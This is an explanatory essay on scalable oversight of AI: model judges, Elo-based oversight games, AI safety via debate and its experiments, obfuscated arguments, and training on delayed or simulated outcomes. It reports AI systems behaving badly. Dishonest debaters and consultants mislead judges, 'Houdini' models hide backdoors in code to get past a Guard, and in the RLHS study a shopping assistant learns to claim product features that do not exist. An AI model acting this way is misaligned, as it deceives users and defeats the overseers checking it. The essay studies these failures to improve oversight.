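Model judges have trouble with specialist questions too. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that three language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and scored between 70 and 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examining committee expected more than 90 percent. Another language model's grades differed substantially from those of the committee, whose members included experienced judges. One exam can't show whether the grading model's weak grasp of the law caused the difference, because such models also have other faults, such as sensitivity to question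 wording.

Even a judge that can answer a question may be unable to grade other answers to it. Recchia and colleagues cite work by Sinha and colleagues, who found that language models often fail to find an input that breaks a subtly faulty program, even when they can write a correct one. Because these are different skills, a judge's exam score is only a rough guide to its ability to grade.

A judge's average error rates can also mislead. Suppose a judge is right 95 percent of the time on half the questions and 55 percent of the time on the other half. Over the whole set, it accepts 75 percent of right answers and 25 percent of wrong ones, a ratio of 3. That ratio is far too low for the first half and far too high for the second, where an overseer most needs to know the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that most automatic evaluations either treat a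 model judge's verdicts as ground truth or use rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times. Its proposed method accounts for both of the judge's rates and can use different rates for different kinds of output. Such a correction can improve an estimate of how often a model is right, but it can't identify which answers a developer should reward.

### Measuring the gap in Elo points

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how oversight gets harder as the gap grows. They treat it as a game between a Guard, which does the overseeing, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They measure strength in Elo points, a rating system from chess in which only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

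1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24 percent of games, and one 400 points behind wins 9 percent.

Each model has a general rating, taken from people's votes on Chatbot Arena, and two ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. Engels and colleagues fitted lines that predict the game ratings from the general rating. A gap of 400 points in general rating can therefore mean a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

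They also consider oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and adding stages helps only when the game already favours the overseer. Suppose that game ratings rise point for point with general ones, and that the overseer faces a 400-point gap. If equally strong models have even odds in the game, a single stage succeeds 9 percent of the time, while two stages of 200 points succeed only about 6 percent of the time (0.24 × 0.24). If the Guard has a 400-point advantage against an equally strong model, a single stage succeeds half the time and two stages succeed 58 percent of the time (0.76 × 0.76).

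The table gives the projected success rates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of stages for each game.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other players, which of them is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
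| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7 percent is by far the highest of the four rates, but it is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, a Guard that played at random would almost never win. All four rates fall further as the gap widens, and debate's levels off near 50 percent.

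These figures can't support a cut-off such as "decline any question if the AI is more than 400 points ahead". They are projections from lines fitted on the assumption that a model's popularity on Chatbot Arena measures its general ability. In the Backdoor Code games that the models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards, far below the projected 90 percent.

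The Guard's falling success rate against stronger Houdinis in Backdoor Code is weak evidence that its judgments were getting worse. To win, a Houdini has to write a program that passes its normal tests, misbehaves on a chosen input and gets past the Guard. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to deceive the Guard than those of weaker models.

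Stronger judges did better in the debate games, while stronger debaters gained no advantage. These results may be too encouraging. Recchia and colleagues note that the questions didn't get harder as the models got stronger, so the better judges may have just known more of the answers. Real overseers will probably face harder questions as models improve.

Most importantly, a rating describes the players, not the question. A person with a calculator can check an AI's factors of 8,051 however strong the AI is, but may be unable to judge a legal argument from a much weaker one. Rating a judge on a particular kind of question would take many rounds with known answers, and a researcher who had those answers could instead directly measure how often the judge accepts right and wrong ones.

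## When does debate make a question fit for a weak judge?

Someone who can't judge a whole legal argument written by an AI may still be able to judge a single sentence of it, but needs help finding the sentence that matters. A second, equally capable AI could point it out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on this principle.

### How debate works

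Irving and colleagues propose a game in which two AI agents see a question and each state an answer. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. Each agent chooses its own answer, so neither has to lie, and both may give the same one. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, agents trained to win should learn to tell the truth, and people can then use their answers without holding a debate each time.

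One of their examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The judge can add, and can check whether one number is prime, but has no time to check all sixteen. The right answer is 6, but one agent, Alice, says 7. She then has to say how many fall in each half, and claims 4 from 1 to 8 and 3 from 9 to 16. The other agent, Bob, knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges the second figure. Alice splits the 3 into 1 from 9 to 12 and 2 from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the 2. She claims 1 from 13 to 14 and 1 from 15 to 16, and he challenges the count for 15 to 16. Alice now has to name a prime in that range, and says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 times 5, so Bob wins.

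This spares the judge little work when there are only 16 numbers, but twenty halvings are enough to narrow a million numbers down to one, and the judge still checks only that one. If Alice had given the right total and the right figure at each split, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to describe the advantage of debate. A judge limited to quick computations can check answers to problems in the class NP, such as finding the factors of 8,051. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in any board game of moderate length, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger than NP.

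The prime example works because Bob knows which half is wrong and the judge can settle the last step. Neither holds for every question. Debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody can show the judge the coin. A judge may also reject a true last step that conflicts with something they already believe. Irving and colleagues list remedies for this, such as training judges or taking a majority vote, and add that it may be enough to know "which questions we cannot confidently judge".

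A debate can also end in a justified refusal. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward an agent that admits it can't settle the question, as long as it can defend that position against an opponent who disagrees. Without this requirement, an agent could win every debate by arguing that nobody can know anything for certain.

### When the judge can't see the evidence

The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a third program, the judge. The judge identified 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, and the dishonest debater had to commit to its digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time.

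Later experiments used QuALITY, the dataset of long stories from the reading tasks. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that a program had verified as genuine. The experiments usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

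Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited people, mostly from New York University's debate team, for all the roles and also tried GPT-4 as a debater. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, and kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument.

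| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate beat consultancy in three of the four rows. In the first row, dishonest consultants persuaded the judge 40 percent of the time. The overall accuracy of 74 percent implies that honest ones persuaded it about 88 percent of the time, so the acceptance ratio was about 2.2. In debate, the judge picked the right answer 84 percent of the time and the wrong one 16 percent, a ratio of about 5. If the AI is right half the time, an overseer could act on the debate verdicts as long as an error did less than about five times as much harm as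 a success did good.

Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. In 52 percent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. The most common problem in debates that ended in a wrong verdict, found in 46 percent of them, was that the honest debater had left out useful evidence. In a quarter of these debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could reply. But debate didn't make the judges good at recognising their own mistakes. Judges who were at least 95 percent sure at the end of a human debate were right 88 percent of the time.

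In the second row, debate made no clear difference, partly because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87 percent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant and only 74 percent when it argued for the right one. More convincing arguments for wrong answers would make consultancy worse. Khan and colleagues found that selecting consultants' arguments more strictly for persuasiveness made the judge less accurate, while doing the same for debaters made the judge more accurate. A lone adviser who is wrong gains from extra tries at convincing the judge, as in the earlier example with ten wrong answers. In a debate the opponent gets the extra tries too, and on these stories the truth was easier to argue for.

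The Khan experiment only selected among a model's outputs, which is a mild substitute for training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained models to win debates against copies of themselves, and this made judges more accurate.

### When the judge can see everything

In all these experiments, the judge did not have the story, so a debater could help just by quoting the right passage. The results don't show that debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but less skill.

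In two earlier studies, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave the judges some access to the story and found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, people had 90 seconds with the text. Seeing relevant extracts made them more accurate, but adding an argument for each answer didn't. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* allowed up to five minutes for each judgment and added a round of counter-arguments. People who saw only the extracts were right 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 72.2 percent for people who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference small enough to be chance.

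The second study also let judges abstain. At first, abstaining scored better than answering only if judges were less than 60 percent sure, and those who read both rounds of arguments were wrong 20.7 percent of the time. When the researchers raised that threshold to 75 percent, wrong verdicts fell to 13.3 percent, but right ones fell about as much, from 72.2 to 64.7 percent. Judges who saw no arguments ended up with almost the same mix of right, wrong and withheld answers, so the arguments made little difference to how well the incentive to abstain worked.

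Michael and colleagues offered three reasons why their result was better. Their judges decided when to end the debate, could ask questions, and couldn't read the story at all. The third reason seems the most likely, since Khan and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions made no difference and that extra rounds didn't help.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this more systematically in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the judge couldn't see the article that held the answer. In the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so any gap between them was one of skill. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and that model and three weaker ones judged.

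Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. When the article was hidden, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than with no help. Every judge did best when given the article, so an overseer who can obtain the missing document should read it instead of holding a debate about it. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better after a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and the other two judges did worse.

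Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore also let the consultant choose its answer, as a real assistant would. It chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type. The judge was about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so the acceptance ratio was about 1. In debates where the first debater chose its answer, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected correct choices somewhat more often.

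Judges were still more accurate overall with the consultant on the hidden-article questions, because it was right 88 percent of the time and they usually agreed with it.

### A critic who is better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the condition that separates debate's successes from its failures. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and defended it. The same model, acting as the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

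The judge saw the whole problem and the whole solution, so the gap was in skill rather than information. Nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything gets a low score even if most solutions are right.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate | Wrong solutions accepted, consultancy → debate |
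|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% | 61% → 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% | 49% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% | 70% → 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% | 42% → 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% | 38% → 43% |

The checking rates cover only correct verdicts. The last column is a rough estimate based on the published counts and the assumption that the proposer was wrong equally often in both versions.

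In the first three pairs, debate made the judge much less likely to accept wrong solutions and had little effect on how often it accepted right ones. In the first pair, the judge accepted about 95 percent of right solutions under both consultancy and debate, but it accepted fewer wrong ones under debate, so its acceptance ratio rose from about 1.6 to 2.9. The share of accepted solutions that were right rose from 81 to 89 percent. With debate, an overseer would therefore benefit from accepting these solutions as long as an error did less than about eight times as much harm as a success did good, compared with about four times under consultancy.

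Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Both conditions held in the first three pairs and failed in the last two. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points better in the small Qwen pair. Every strong model in the experiment, including the two that gave no benefit, was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so it isn't enough for checking to be easier than solving.

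A programming problem about trees shows how a judge can check a critic's claim. The program had to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total, or report that no such tree existed. It reported that none existed only when the total was below n. Without a critic, the first judge accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. The judge derived this bound itself, then tested the program with three nodes and a total of 3, and found that it returned a tree with a total of 5.

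In another problem, the gpt-oss critic warned that a program would fail on the input 0, where the correct output is 1. The judge replied with a table that incorrectly listed 0 as a special case for which the program prints 1. The program has no such special case and prints 4. The judge had everything it needed to find the error, but it accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

Where debate helped, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing every later speech left 94 to 99 percent of the verdicts unchanged. A developer can therefore save money by asking for only one critique. The result is less favourable to debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it, because the experiment gives no evidence that a longer exchange narrows a dispute down to a step the judge can settle.

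The judge also scored within 3 points of the critic's own score in all three successful pairs, so it was largely adopting the critic's view. That is fine when the critic is trying to be accurate, as it was here. Nobody had trained these critics to win, and a critic that had learned to mislead might do more damage to the accuracy of a judge that relies on it this much.

The gain from debate also depends on how well the judge does alone. For the first pair, giving the judge simpler instructions reduced the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Replacing the judge with the 122-billion-parameter model reduced it to 3.3, and making both changes reduced it to 1.9, which could be due to chance. The gain shrank because scores without a critic rose, while scores after debate hardly changed. A developer who has a better judge available may get most of the benefit by using it. Adding a second consultant with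 its own solution is no substitute, since it brought no clear improvement for one pair and made the judge worse for another.

### Testing the critic before relying on it

Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for the two conditions. The overseer collects a small sample of questions with known answers, of the kind it wants to judge. The judge grades some proposed answers alone, the critic grades the same ones, and the overseer compares their accuracy. The overseer also reads the judge's explanations to see whether it works through the critic's objections or merely repeats them. If the critic is clearly better at grading and the judge checks its objections, debate is worth using on that kind of question. Otherwise, the overseer should route the questions elsewhere or decline them.

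The sample needs reliable labels. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, debate raised the judge's false-positive rate to 90 percent, from 30 percent when the judge saw only the answer. They traced the increase to faulty problem descriptions and tests, and a later review flagged faults in 57 percent of the benchmark's tasks. In a pilot on mathematics, a critic approved a solution without checking the step the whole argument depended on. Grading against an answer key would count that as a success because the solution's final number was correct.

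Five pairs of models is also a very small sample. Both conditions failed together in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether a good critic would help a judge that doesn't check, or whether a mediocre critic would help a judge that does. A language model scored the judges' checking, and no person has confirmed its scores. The experiment covered only grading, and nobody trained a policy on the resulting verdicts.

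The most serious limit is that code and logic puzzles have answer keys. Elasky and colleagues hope that a critic could also find a hidden assumption in a research proposal, but they didn't test this. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, an overseer can't measure whether the critic is better than the judge. The overseer would have to run the test on similar questions with answer keys and hope the result carries over.

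### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob could expose Alice because he knew which half of her count was wrong. In other debates, a debater may know that an argument is wrong but not where the error is. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in 2020 as "obfuscated arguments". The debater on the wrong side builds a long, complicated argument, and the honest debater has no short reply. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, traces the discovery to studies with human debaters at OpenAI.

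Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a quick test, which proves that the number has factors without revealing what they are. Alice argues that there is no factor in the lower half of the range where one could be, and none in the upper half. At least one of those statements is false, but with known methods neither debater can find out which in a reasonable time. Bob has to guess which half to challenge, then guess again at each of about a thousand further halvings, so he will almost certainly end up challenging a true statement and lose. The judge could run the quick test too, so this question needs no debate, but most claims have no such test.

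Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so questioning her won't reveal it. If the judge treats an argument as sound whenever nobody can point to a flaw, dishonest debaters will win by making their arguments longer. If the judge rejects every such argument, honest debaters lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish. Either way, the judge treats right and wrong conclusions alike, so the acceptance ratio is 1.

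Part of the difficulty is how much computation the honest debater has to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the 2018 scheme relied on an honest debater who could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system can do. They designed versions in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows much more slowly with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

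The same three researchers returned to obfuscated arguments in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, as Alice does. The estimator gives the probability that each one is true, and doesn't have to say which is false. The prover then picks one of those probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. An estimator who knows that one of a thousand smaller claims is false, but can't tell which, can honestly give each a 99.9 percent chance of being true. The prover can beat that estimate only by knowing more about a particular claim.

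Debate works here under an assumption called stability: small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not change the conclusion much. An argument that depends on a thousand steps all being true fails this requirement. If each step independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being true, the whole argument has about a 37 percent chance, but at 99.99 percent it has about a 90 percent chance. No judge can reliably tell 99.9 from 99.99 percent, so the prover must find another argument, for example one in which several lines of evidence support each important point, so that a small error in any of them matters little.

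The guarantee therefore covers only conclusions that have a stable argument the prover can find. It also requires the estimator to have about as much computing power as the prover, and the judge to answer the small questions at the end correctly. It is unclear how many important questions meet these conditions. UK AISI said nobody had tested the method in practice and suggested trying it first with human participants. An overseer could consider declining questions without a stable argument, but may find it hard to tell whether none exists or the prover just failed to find one.

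### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Every version of debate ends with somebody answering small questions, and people get some small questions systematically wrong. A dishonest debater can win if the dispute ends on just one of those questions. In 2025 UK AISI proposed a rule that tolerates some of these errors, even if nobody knows which questions people get wrong.

The proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. Alice tries to establish a statement and Bob tries to defeat it. Before they argue, Bob picks up to a fraction ε of all the questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of these, his answer replaces the judge's. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only if her conclusion would survive any set of errors of that size.

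Suppose the judge might have to answer any of 1,000 equally likely questions, and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can choose 10 on which to overrule the judge. If Alice's conclusion depends on one judgment, Bob overrules it and she loses. If it needs a majority of 25 separate judgments, and the judge would decide all 25 in her favour, Bob can reverse 10 and she still has a majority of 15. Alice's statement may be true even when she loses, so an overseer should treat her loss as a reason to decline the question, not as proof that she is wrong.

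A set like this could be too large to write down. UK AISI proposes saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy, one question at a time, whether it would overrule the judge. Sampling questions at random shows whether the copy would overrule the judge too often. The institute is less sure what the rule guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power, because Bob can then use only sets that he can describe efficiently.

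UK AISI itself raises a more serious difficulty, which is that the fraction of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose which questions to put to the judge. They may steer towards strange ones that rarely come up in ordinary life, and people could get most of those wrong. This is adverse selection again, now affecting the small questions on which the debate relies. Developers could instead define ε over the questions they observe trained debaters asking, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

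One of two further objections from commenters on the proposal was that a small share of all questions may include everything relevant to a particular dispute. If Bob sees the statement before choosing his set, he can use his whole allowance on the few questions that bear on it, and Alice may lose even when she is right. In the example with 1,000 questions, she is safe only because more judgments support her conclusion than Bob can reverse.

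The other objection was that nobody can measure ε, since many of the questions we would want to ask people have no ground truth to compare their answers with. A reply suggested two partial solutions. Larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, and comparing these with the judge's would give some idea of its error rate, provided developers know which questions to sample. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The reply acknowledges that this "isn't amazing". This method would set ε by how much caution a developer can tolerate, and the judge's real error rate could still be higher than ε.

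## What if the right answer will be known only later?

The right answer to some questions becomes known only after the judge has ruled. For example, a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for a television with 8K resolution, gets a confident recommendation, buys the set and rates the conversation five out of five. The television arrives the next week and turns out to be 4K.

The customer rated the assistant before knowing how the purchase would turn out, so the rating could only reflect a prediction, and the assistant had supplied most of the evidence for it. An assistant trained on such ratings can get higher ones by making customers hopeful. The shop's assistant can also read the specifications, while the customer can't. But waiting for the outcome would be a problem even if both had the same information. Nobody knows what a pension fund will be worth in 2050, so even a judge who has read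 everything the AI has read is still grading a forecast, and the most persuasive forecast may not be the best one.

### Late outcomes and missing ones

The buyer eventually finds out whether the television is 8K, but a customer who ignores the advice and leaves never learns whether the recommended set would have been suitable. Many outcomes become known only if somebody follows the advice. An overseer that keeps records can work out q, the share of accepted answers that were right. It can't work out what share of the right answers, or of the wrong ones, it accepts, because it never learns which rejected answers were right. Where mistakes do little damage, it could find out by accepting, at random, a few answers it would otherwise reject.

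Other questions can never be settled. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a paper on forecasting such questions, discusses whether a mask mandate would reduce deaths from COVID-19. A country either has the mandate or doesn't, so nobody sees both death tolls. Asking for the expected deaths "if there is a mandate" doesn't solve this, because a forecaster who believes that mandates save lives may still predict more deaths with one, thinking that governments impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. Karger and colleagues therefore ask what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged. This is the right question, but no later event will answer it.

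Vague wording can also leave a question unsettled. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that if a forecast refers to "a significant number" of something, it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether the forecast came true. An overseer who plans to wait for an outcome should first write down what will count as one.

### Rating a purchase before and after

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a shopping assistant learns from ratings that come too early. Their simulated shop offered three versions of a product, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant could see the features, so customers had to ask about them. Each customer had one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers. Each customer talked to two assistants, made their choices and said which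 service they preferred. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

They scored the customer's real benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price the customer paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

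When customers gave feedback right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the real benefit fell to −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 percent of customers must have bought something unsuitable. The assistant had learned to claim features that the products didn't have.

In the other version, customers first learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement. Satisfaction reached only 0.41, but the real benefit rose to 0.18 during training. Similar reversals occurred when the assistant recommended restaurants or online courses.

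Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants on 200 people, who chose products in ten of the same scenarios.

| Result with human customers | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
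| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary developer would see only the first row, which gives no reason to prefer either assistant. Participants noticed the difference only when they learned what they had bought. The study was short and nobody spent their own money, but participants had no obvious reason to be more gullible than real shoppers.

### Why an inaccurate simulation can help

During training, a language model simulated the outcome, and no product was delivered. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation must be independent of what the assistant told the customer, but needn't be accurate.

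Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulation is wrong at random 20 percent of the time. Customers then hear good news 80 percent of the time if they bought a suitable television and 20 percent of the time if they bought an unsuitable one. These errors weaken the reward for honesty, but the assistant still gets more reward for honesty than for dishonesty, and its choice of words can't change the error rate. With immediate ratings, the customer's error depends entirely on the assistant's words. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of a less accurate simulation by replacing the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model. The real benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71.

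The protection disappears if the simulator reads the conversation, because the assistant can then mislead the simulator too. Even if the simulator doesn't read it, the assistant can still choose which product to recommend, so if the simulator always overrates one brand, training will favour recommending that brand. The simulator's errors must therefore also be unrelated to the advice. This is much harder to guarantee for advice about, say, an economic policy than for the shop, which was easy to simulate because the outcome depended on a list of product features.

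An accurate outcome can also be incomplete. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant recommended a $950 model without mentioning a $770 one that also had them. The customer learned that the racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. When customers instead received full information about every option, their satisfaction more closely matched how much they actually benefited.

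### What waiting costs

The alternative to simulation is to wait for the real outcome. If waiting settles the question for certain but uses up a share c of the benefit, it is worth p·(1 − c)·G per question in the earlier notation. The judge in the worked example accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and half of all answers are right. If gains and losses are both 1, acting on this judge's verdict now is worth 0.3 and waiting is worth 0.5·(1 − c), so waiting is better if it uses up less than 40 percent of the benefit. If the loss from an error is 5 instead, acting now is worth −0.1, so declining is better, and so is waiting, even if it uses up most of the benefit.

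Some effects continue for years, but the overseer has to stop watching at some point. Liang and colleagues show that if later effects count for steadily less, the error from stopping shrinks exponentially the longer the overseer watches. If each period counts 90 percent as much as the one before, 12 percent of the possible value remains after 20 periods, and 0.5 percent after 50. This result helps little when the most important effects come last.

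Waiting has another drawback in training: the developer may have replaced the model that produced the answers by the time the outcomes arrive. Grades that take five years are useful for deciding what to believe about a method, but they are nearly useless for training a model this month. A simulation takes seconds, and declining to judge takes no time but gives the model no training signal about the question.

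### Grading an early sign

An overseer who can't wait for the outcome may be able to grade a proxy, something measurable now that usually correlates with the outcome. In breast screening, a familiar proxy is the number of cancers doctors find at the screening itself.

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray. The AI system assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The detection results came first. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent.

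A higher detection rate doesn't prove that a system is better, because a system that found many slow-growing cancers and missed some dangerous ones would also raise it. The missed cancers appear later, between screenings, and doctors call them interval cancers. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the interval-cancer results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI didn't raise the rate by more than 20 percent, and it did show that.

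Calculating the share of cancers that screening had caught also required the later figure. With AI the share was 6.4 out of 7.95, or 80.5 percent, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In this case the early proxy had pointed in the right direction, but interval cancers are also a proxy. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

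The researchers used an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women to confirm that detection hadn't fallen, which is a reason to continue a trial but not yet to adopt the system everywhere. Using detection as a training reward would be riskier, because a model could get a higher reward by flagging harmless cancers, much as Wen and colleagues' model learned to write programs that passed two easy tests.

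### Learning from questions that have resolved

Developers can avoid both proxies and simulations by training on predictions whose outcomes are already in. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, took news articles published up to a certain date and generated questions about what would happen next. A model called Qwen3-32B read the articles and gave a probability p for each event. A second model, which had access to later news, determined whether the event had happened. The reward was

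y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really believes. A model that thinks an event has a 70 percent chance loses on average by saying either 60 or 90.

After the model was trained on 5,120 questions, its Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so the model was hardly better than that before training. A model seven times larger, without this training, scored 0.211.

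The second model never saw the forecasts, so the forecaster couldn't persuade it. But any consistent errors in its answers could still bias the forecaster. For instance, if the second model recorded "no" whenever it found no news report, the forecaster would learn to underestimate the probability of events that newspapers seldom cover.

A forecaster may also score well by looking up the answer. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a small model to do its own web searches on more than 2,100 resolved questions, and had to filter out pages published after each question's cut-off date. Its calibration (how well its stated probabilities matched what happened) improved by 30 to 40 percent, and it roughly tied with Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5 percent of the cost. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes a stricter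 precaution, using training questions that resolved only after the model had finished working on them, so there was no answer online to find.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) poses questions as of a past date and supplies only what had been published by then, but notes that a model may still have learned the outcome in training. To rule this out, the date must come after the model's training data ends, which leaves only a few months of questions for testing a new model.

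The questions in Turtel and colleagues' experiment resolved within days or weeks. The experiment doesn't show that a model trained on them would also forecast well over twenty years, where the evidence is different and mistakes have much more time to add up.

### Scoring forecasts that won't resolve for years

A forecast of when something will happen can be scored in part. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) studies the case where observation stops on a fixed date. If a model predicts when a bridge will need replacing and the overseer checks after five years, the overseer can score only the part of the forecast that covers those years. That score can't distinguish between two forecasts that agree about the first five years, however much they disagree about the next fifty.

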